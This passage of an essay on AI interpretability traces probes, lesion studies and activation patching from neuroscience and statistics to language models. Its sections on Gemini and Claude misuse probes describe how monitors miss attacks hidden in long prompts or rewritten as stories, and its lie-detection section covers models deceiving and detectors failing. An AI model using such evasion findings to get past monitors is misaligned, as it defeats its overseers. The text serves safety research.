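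If a classifier does better than chance on scans it was not trained on, the brain activity carries information about the picture, but the brain may not use that information. Someone could probably work out which program a computer is running from the noise of its fan, even though the computer doesn't use the noise. Neuroscientists have worried about this problem for as long as they have used decoding.

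### The same procedure on a language model

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects a few thousand prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless. The researcher runs the model on them, records an activation $x$ for each prompt at one layer, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot x + b))}$$

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The last step is to test the probe on prompts that were not in the training data.

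Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A prompt with the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$ gets $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, so $p$ is 0.82. A prompt with $(0.2, 0.8)$ gets $-1.4$, so $p$ is 0.20. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. They fitted one to every layer of networks that classify images, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Other researchers soon used probes to look for grammar in language models, and found that a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

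In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised the words. Probes that were small neural networks did almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on real parts of speech. Linear probes did much worse on the arbitrary labels, which makes their success on the real ones more informative.

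### The dead salmon

Neuroscience also had trouble with spurious findings. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested so many of them. If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will seem to respond even if none do.

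The finding disappears after a standard correction for the number of tests, which is what the study was meant to show. But *Go Figure* (2025) notes that the original study's only figure showed the results before correction, and many readers misunderstood it. It reports a scan of a new dead salmon, with figures showing the results before and after correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. A researcher can run the complete analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism being studied and check whether the analysis finds one anyway. The paper's example is BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. A probe on this network could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

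The paper turns this into a test. The researcher fits the same probe to the trained model and to, say, 100 randomised copies, then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

If four random copies match the trained model, $p$ is about 0.05. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable.

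The other layers may still contain the information. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect a word like "awful". The test measures how much the trained layers add to that. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the locations of places from their names and randomised only the layers after the initial word representations. Those representations alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38, and by the last layers the trained model did clearly better than the randomised one. Beating chance was too easy a standard here, as it was for the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random networks.

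Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the network contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the network and observe the effect.

### Lesions in a video game chip

The lesion study is neuroscience's classic way of doing this, but it is hard to judge how well lesions work when nobody knows how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried them on a system that people do understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip used in early computers and game consoles. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

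They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, by forcing each into the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first image. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference, and for another 1,560, it stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. By the usual reasoning in lesion studies, the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game.

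Each transistor does a small part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and none is dedicated to Donkey Kong. If only one of the tested games needs that operation in its start-up code, disabling the transistor stops only that game. Testing different games would have produced a different list of such transistors. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it was a mistake to treat a game's need for a transistor as a description of what the transistor does.

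Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods:

- They looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few did so strongly, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- They used Granger causality, which asks whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It found some real connections. In Pitfall, though, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the other registers.
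- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

The last result is close to a success for decoding, because the chip does use both signals. But someone who learned only this would still not know how the chip runs a program.

### Which of the chip's lessons apply to neural networks

Jonas and Kording could read and change every part of their simulated chip, and they still ran into these problems. AI researchers have the same access to a model's activations, but that access alone may not be enough to avoid them.

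They lacked control over the task. They ran whole games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to perform one isolated computation, and they thought lesions would be far more meaningful if the experimenter could also control exactly which code the chip ran. This control is easy to get with a language model. A researcher can write two prompts that differ in a single word, or a thousand such pairs, and see which components matter for the difference. The researcher can also replace a component's value with the one it had on the other prompt, rather than just switching the component off. This is the idea behind activation patching.

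In one respect, networks are harder to study with lesions than the chip. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Switching off just one changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both stops the output. Researchers have seen this in real language models, where other components make up for the one they removed.

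Language models also have no circuit diagram to check conclusions against. Jonas and Kording could tell that their conclusions were wrong because engineers had designed the chip and knew what each part was for. A researcher who makes a similar mistake about a component of a language model may never find out.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

A company filtering dangerous requests can ignore most of this, but it needs the probe to work on requests unlike those in its training data.

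Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of prompt, including some that hid an attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The simplest design, which averages a linear probe's score over all tokens, missed 99% of these hidden attacks.

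The arithmetic explains why. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost exactly what it would be without the attack. The researchers' chosen design instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so it is no longer a linear probe. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, with instructions to read each prompt and classify it:

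| | Average of linear scores | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The probe is about as accurate as the language model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Combining the two gave fewer errors than using either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. These results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

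Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores. They kept the probe linear but changed its training to concentrate the penalty on the tokens it scores as most likely to be harmful. This avoids penalizing the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation.

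In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. People paid to break it spent about 1,700 hours trying and found one serious weakness. The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two classifiers that read the text.

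Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests another advantage, that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. The results for Gemini are less encouraging. The chosen probe was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at catching known jailbreaks but missed twice as many attacks as Flash did when another model had rewritten them as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

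Probes have still spread quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying them against cyber misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of AI.

### Probes for lies

Many researchers most want a probe that detects when a model is lying. Such probes often look excellent in early tests. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

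When a probe fails to detect deception, the activations may still contain the information it needed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others. The probes often transferred poorly, although the activations contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest answers in every case. A probe apparently learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, including features particular to those examples.

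The most demanding test so far uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes its hardest part, in which a model that has been shown to know the answer to a hazardous question denies knowing it. On this part, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

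A good score on these questions could be misleading too. Nearly all the lies are some version of "I don't know", so checking whether the answer denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked at 190 of Llama's answers that all read "I do not know the answer." and of which 78 were lies. They tried directions based on the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. These directions did no better than random ones at telling the lies from the honest denials.

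Another direction did better. To find it, the researchers took questions whose answers the model knew and questions whose answers nobody could know, put the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But the researchers also tested six detectors at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model.

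Some evidence points the other way. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models detects deception in two others, and across languages, even after the researchers made the honest prompts as long as the lying ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built separate probes for different types of deception. The probe for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases, partly because many of the probes seemed to pick up a shared signal of deceptive intent. Even if such a signal exists, it could be too weak, or too mixed up with wording, to be of much use for detecting deception.

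A more basic difficulty is knowing which examples are lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label. It compares the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays once it is outside. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that lies when told to play a dishonest character may only be following the instruction. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. A probe trained on such examples could score very well and still miss a model that deceives its developers for reasons of its own.

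### Why decoding moved more easily than sparse coding

Decoding and sparse coding both came from the study of vision and work on the same activations, but decoding requires much less. A probe can succeed if harmful and harmless activations fall mostly on different sides of a boundary, even if the model has no single concept of harm. Sparse coding has to find the model's actual features. A researcher can check in an afternoon, using labelled prompts, whether the activations separate this way, but has no such check for whether sparse coding has found the right features.

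Neuroscience also contributed less to decoding in AI than it seems. Neuroscientists and AI researchers both took the linear classifier from statistics, and Alain and Bengio could have invented probes without neuroscience. Neuroscience's more distinctive contribution is its long experience with what decoding can't show. AI researchers have drawn on some of that experience, including the dead salmon study, but they developed other checks themselves, such as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

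The probes that work best serve a different purpose from most decoding in neuroscience. Haxby, Kamitani and Tong wanted to learn about the brain, whereas Google and Anthropic want an alarm. Houkes and Zwart would call this a creative transfer and expect neuroscience's warnings about decoding to be insufficient, and they were. Neuroscientists don't have to deal with people in a scanner hiding a picture among 900,000 others or redrawing it to fool the classifier. Both companies had to discover the equivalent problems through testing, then redesign their probes or training to handle them.

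Decoding seems to depend heavily on having correct labels. Kamitani and Tong always had them because they had chosen the stripes. For harmful requests, an expert can read a prompt and label it. For lies, the label depends on what the model believes and intends, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. Al Zami and colleagues partly solved this problem for one narrow kind of lie by checking beforehand whether a model knew an answer, but there is no comparable check yet for what a model intends.

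## Did causal mediation analysis find where a model does its work?

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find, and disabling a component is only a crude test of use. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, is more precise. It measures how much of a cause's established effect passes through one intermediate step, called the mediator.

### Smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks

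People who stop smoking have fewer heart attacks. Lower blood pressure may account for part of the benefit, and other changes in the body for the rest. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland worked out how to define the two parts, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses this case to explain the idea. Suppose one smoker's chance of avoiding a heart attack over the next ten years looks like this:

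| | Blood pressure as if still smoking | Blood pressure as if stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on smoking | 90% | 93% |
| Stops | 94% | 96% |

Stopping smoking raises the chance from 90% to 96%, so the total effect is 6 percentage points. If the person stopped but their blood pressure stayed at the level smoking had caused, the gain would be 4 points, which is the pure direct effect. If they kept smoking but had the blood pressure that stopping would have given them, the gain would be 3 points, which is the pure indirect effect.

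These add up to 7 points, not 6, because lower blood pressure helps this person less once they have stopped smoking. Robins and Greenland also defined a total indirect effect, which is the total effect minus the pure direct effect, or 2 points here. So lowering this person's blood pressure has an effect of 3 points if they still smoke and 2 points if they have stopped.

In symbols, let $a$ stand for stopping and $a'$ for going on smoking, let $M(a)$ be the blood pressure that results from $a$, and let $Y$ be the outcome:

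$$\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

PDE and PIE are the pure direct and pure indirect effects. Some recent work on neural networks uses NIE, the natural indirect effect, to mean Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. The name comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which used it for the pure indirect effect. Pearl explained that indirect effects had been hard to define because a researcher can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but can't block the direct route by holding any variable constant. Giving the mediator the value it would have had under the other treatment solves this.

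Medical researchers can't observe the 93% or the 94%, since nobody both smokes and has the blood pressure of their non-smoking self. Pearl showed that they can estimate such quantities from ordinary data:

$$E[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid a, m]\,P(m \mid a')$$

That is, they take the average outcome at each blood pressure $m$ among people who stopped, and weight it by how common that blood pressure is among people who still smoke. The formula needs strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, such as a gene that raises blood pressure and also damages the heart. A person's outcome after stopping, at a given blood pressure, must also be unrelated to the blood pressure they would have had if they had kept smoking. No experiment can check this last assumption, because no one can observe the same person both stopping and continuing to smoke.

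### Rome or Paris

This obstacle doesn't arise with a neural network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that a researcher can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Researchers can therefore measure all four cells of the table directly, without assuming anything about hidden causes.

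The practical form of the method is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. A convenient measure of the output is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Suppose this gap is 4 for the Colosseum and −4 for the Louvre, so the total effect of changing the landmark is 8. The researcher then chooses a component, for instance the MLP in layer 10 (the small network that follows the attention heads), and can patch it in two directions:

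- Noising: run the Colosseum prompt, but give the component its activation from the Louvre prompt. If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the component's NIE is 3.
- Denoising: run the Louvre prompt, but give the component its activation from the Colosseum prompt. If the gap rises from −4 to −2, the component's PIE is 2.

Noising tests whether the component's usual activation is necessary for the model to answer "Rome", and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest, usually over many pairs of prompts.

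A patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a place, so components that deal with English or with places in general will seem to do nothing. A researcher could look for the components that represent the language by patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead.

Patching has become a standard tool, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes it available to non-experts in a web browser. In its example, the user drags the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's prediction changes from Rome to Paris.

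### Pronouns, landmarks and names

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%. The researchers then looked for the components responsible for this kind of effect. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing just 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. A copy of the model with random weights did not show this pattern.

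In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for facts in the same way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes Meng's procedure, causal tracing, with a prompt about the Space Needle. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, which dropped to 0.1% when random noise scrambled the landmark's name. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which ones restore the answer. This is a form of denoising. On average, restoring MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect.

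Meng's team concluded that these MLPs were a good place to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, alters the output matrix $W$ of one MLP:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W'k = v$$

Here $k$ is the MLP's internal activation for the subject, and $v$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME chooses the lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ to satisfy the second equation while changing the MLP's other outputs as little as possible. The method worked well, and many people took its success as evidence that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

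Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching and related interventions to trace how GPT-2 small performs an entire task. The prompt might describe Mary and John going to a shop and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report that the model makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one on average. In Wang's account, some early heads detect that one name occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and a few "name mover" heads in later layers use this to copy the other name to the output. The whole circuit has 26 heads. Researchers know its details unusually well, so they often use it to test new methods of finding circuits.

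### Editing facts in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they measured the tracing effect, then tried to replace the fact with a false one by editing that layer with ROME. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

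If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

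ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation to predict, so the correlation at that layer is weaker evidence against tracing. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a prompt with a scrambled subject. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even in tracing's best case, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the tracing results.

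Causal tracing did suggest which token to edit, and ROME works better at the last token of the subject than elsewhere. But tracing did worse than one of the simplest possible baselines for choosing a layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that locating a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing shows where information about the fact is present as the model runs. An edit only has to add a strong enough signal to the residual stream somewhere, and it can override what other layers have written there.

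### A patch through an unused route

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as a single direction in its activation. Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction can give a convincing result for the wrong reason. They begin with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It computes three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect if it weren't always zero.

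Suppose the input is 1, so the internal numbers are $(1, 0, 1)$. A researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5, which is $(5, 0, 5)$, but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The activations differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch adds half of that to each of the first two. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5. But the patch didn't change the third number, which is the only one that normally carries the input to the output. It used the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which affects the output but is normally 0.

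Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in so small a network, the distinction depends partly on how one draws the axes. They then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation procedure to search the layer-8 MLP for a direction that carries the order of the two names, although Wang's team had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Patching along the best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When Makelov's team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

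A direction can also pass the same tests. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching along one direction changed the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't read lowered the figure to 127.5%, close to the 123.6% from patching the entire activation. Patching a single direction can therefore work, but its effect on the output isn't enough to show that it has.

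The illusion may also explain the puzzle about editing. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP, and that these interventions depended almost entirely on the part of the direction that normally has no effect. An edit could therefore succeed in many layers by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the fact was stored in those layers.

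### When one component stands in for another

Patching can also miss components that matter. Wang's team found backup heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of what the model had lost, so a component would seem to contribute only about 30% of what it does. Wang's team found the backup heads by disabling groups of heads together, guided by guesses about what the heads did. Without such guesses, researchers would have many combinations to test, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

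Heimersheim and Nanda explain the problem with two simple cases. Suppose the output is on only if a component and the rest of the model both supply a signal (AND), or if at least one of them does (OR). Both supply it on the clean prompt, which is the one that produces the behaviour, and neither does on the corrupted prompt:

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, $Y(a)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with corrupted component, $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 0 | 1 |
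| Corrupted run with clean component, $Y(a', M(a))$ | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect (NIE) | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising effect (PIE) | 0 | 1 |

Noising reveals components that are all needed (AND) but misses those where any one is enough (OR), and denoising does the opposite. A backup head is like the OR case because its partner can perform the function alone.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that these are two examples of something much more general. They proved that for any component of a transformer

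$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

where INT is the interaction between the component and everything that goes around it:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Adding $\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ to INT cancels two terms and leaves $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, the NIE. For AND, INT is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For OR, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. In the smoking example, it is $96 - 93 - 94 + 90 = -1$, which is the 2 points minus the 3.

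Information in a transformer can always bypass a component through the residual stream. It can also bypass an attention head through the other heads in the same layer. When a researcher patches one component, the information that bypasses it still comes from the original prompt, and later layers combine it with the patched output in ways that aren't simply additive.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out how large the interaction can be. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts and $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass, then

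$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If either change is zero, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively, the interaction vanishes. It tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly alike.

To see how much this matters, they ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when the prompt replaced them with three different names. On a task in which the model must complete a date range with a later year, it was 0.513. Correlations for these last two comparisons were lower in larger models, as low as 0.15 for names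 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for dates in GPT-2 XL. With correlations that low, two researchers who patched the same model in opposite directions would get almost unrelated lists of important heads.

Some heads in the Mary and John circuit show how far apart the two measures can be. The figures are changes in the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
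|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Passes on the repeated name's position | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

Head 6 in layer 9 ranks second out of 144 by PIE but 142nd by NIE, which makes it look harmful. Using PIE instead would exclude the interaction, but PIE almost entirely misses the heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone gives the rest of the circuit no useful input.

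Groups of components also interact. Replacing the activations of all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the score gap by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's activations have been replaced. A head's own interaction also doesn't show which other heads it depends on. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have negative interactions, as one would expect of a backup, but their effects hardly changed when the researchers disabled the name movers.

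### Why the warning came late

In 2005, long before anyone patched a language model, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl described the underlying problem, which arises when a variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. In the smoking example, weight is such a variable. People who quit smoking often gain weight, which affects both their blood pressure and their heart. To isolate the path through blood pressure, weight would need to have the value it has after the person quits when it acts on blood pressure, and the value it has while the person smokes when it acts on the heart. They called such a variable a "recanting witness" and showed that standard experiments can't recover the effect along the path when one is present. In a transformer, the residual stream is a recanting witness for every component.

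Vig and colleagues cited the 2005 paper, so the warning was not simply lost. They also stated, in a footnote and an appendix, that their direct and indirect effects would add up to the total only if there was no interaction. They checked attention heads and found that the effects roughly added up. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, this was because the prompts differed by a single pronoun, "she" or "he". But Vig and colleagues also found that the separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, whereas changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. They reported this as an interesting fact about gender bias, but it was also a sign that effects measured one at a time could be badly misleading.

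Two things probably kept others from following this up. First, much of the statistical literature on mediation is about estimating effects from data in which each person receives only one treatment. AI researchers could skip that problem, and may have assumed they could skip the associated warnings too. They can measure $Y(a, M(a'))$ in a neural network, but the effects of two routes still may not sum to the total effect. Second, the method spread under names such as causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, which would not lead a newcomer to the work of Robins and Greenland.

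The available tests were also too easy. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them, because the compiler keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method could therefore pass this benchmark and still fail on a trained model. Practitioners learned about the problem from experience. Heimersheim and Nanda warned in 2024 that noising and denoising are not symmetric, two years before the proof explained why.

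### What a patch is evidence for

Activation patching measures the effect of an intervention more reliably than mediation analysis usually can in medicine. If replacing a head's activation changes the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris", that particular replacement caused the change on that prompt. This is better evidence of a component's influence than a probe can give. The size of that influence depends on the prompts and on what the rest of the model is doing, so patching one component on one pair of prompts doesn't show how much it contributes in general. A careful researcher therefore patches in both directions and tries several kinds of corrupted prompt.

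Claims about what an activation contains need further controls. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) studied prompts that trick models into wrong answers to mathematics problems. In two settings, patches from a clean run restored the right answer, but Tai found no large advantage over patches of random numbers. The patches may have worked by disrupting the trick instead of supplying the answer.

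Activation patching is weakest as evidence of where a model stores knowledge. A component late in the model can restore an answer because it has received the correct information from earlier layers, even if its own weights contain none of it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore swaps weights instead of activations. The researchers move one component's weights into a base model from a version trained further to follow instructions, then measure how much of the trained version's internal response to instructions appears. The components that supplied this response tended to lie in earlier layers than those that combined and used it. The researchers also used their results to decide how to merge specialised models, and got better average performance than with the other merging methods they tried. This suggests that locating an ability in the weights can help researchers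 change a model, although weights also interact, and the method needs two models that differ in that ability.

Overall, causal mediation analysis has worked well as an experimental technique but has been disappointing as a way to find where a model does its work. It is widely used and has produced detailed accounts of a few behaviours, mostly in small models. The experiments above did not decide whether a company released a model or how it trained one. Suppose a developer wanted to remove instructions for making a weapon from a model and used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The results on GPT-J suggest that this choice would be no better than a fixed default layer, and a successful edit would not show that the original knowledge was gone. The developer would have to test for that separately by rephrasing the request, asking in other languages, and trying to train the knowledge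 back in.

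## Did mechanism design from economics give AI systems a reason to be honest?

Researchers use probes and patches to try to find out what happens inside a model. Economists usually manage without this kind of knowledge about people. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the human brain makes choices. The auctioneer relies on rules that give bidders a reason to reveal what they would pay. If developers could find similar rules for AI systems, a model might report what it knows because honesty gave it the best outcome.

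### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested people produce the result the designer wants. The main difficulty is that people may lie about things the designer doesn't know. A classic solution is the auction that William Vickrey described in 1961. Everyone bids in secret, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Ann. If she bids £80, she will lose to a rival who bids £90, and she won't pay any less when she wins, because her own bid doesn't set the price. If she bids £120, she may win at a price above £100. So she can't do better than to bid £100.

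Rules are incentive compatible if honesty is every participant's best strategy. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the concept to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973. In its strictest form, it requires

$$V\big(F(t, s),\, t\big) \;\ge\; V\big(F(r, s),\, t\big)$$

for every participant. Here $t$ is what the participant privately knows, $r$ is any false report, and $s$ is whatever the others report. The rule $F$ turns the reports into an outcome, and $V$ is the value of that outcome to a participant who knows $t$.

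During the 1970s, economists also proved the revelation principle. Whatever a designer can achieve with any set of rules, they can also achieve with rules under which everyone honestly reports their private information. The designer can collect the reports and then play the original game on each person's behalf, as that person would have played it. Nobody gains by lying, because the designer is already doing the best for them. A designer therefore only has to search among rules that reward honest reports.

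In the principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose knowledge or effort the principal can't fully observe. A shop owner who can't tell whether sales fell because of bad weather or a lazy manager might offer the manager a share of the profits.

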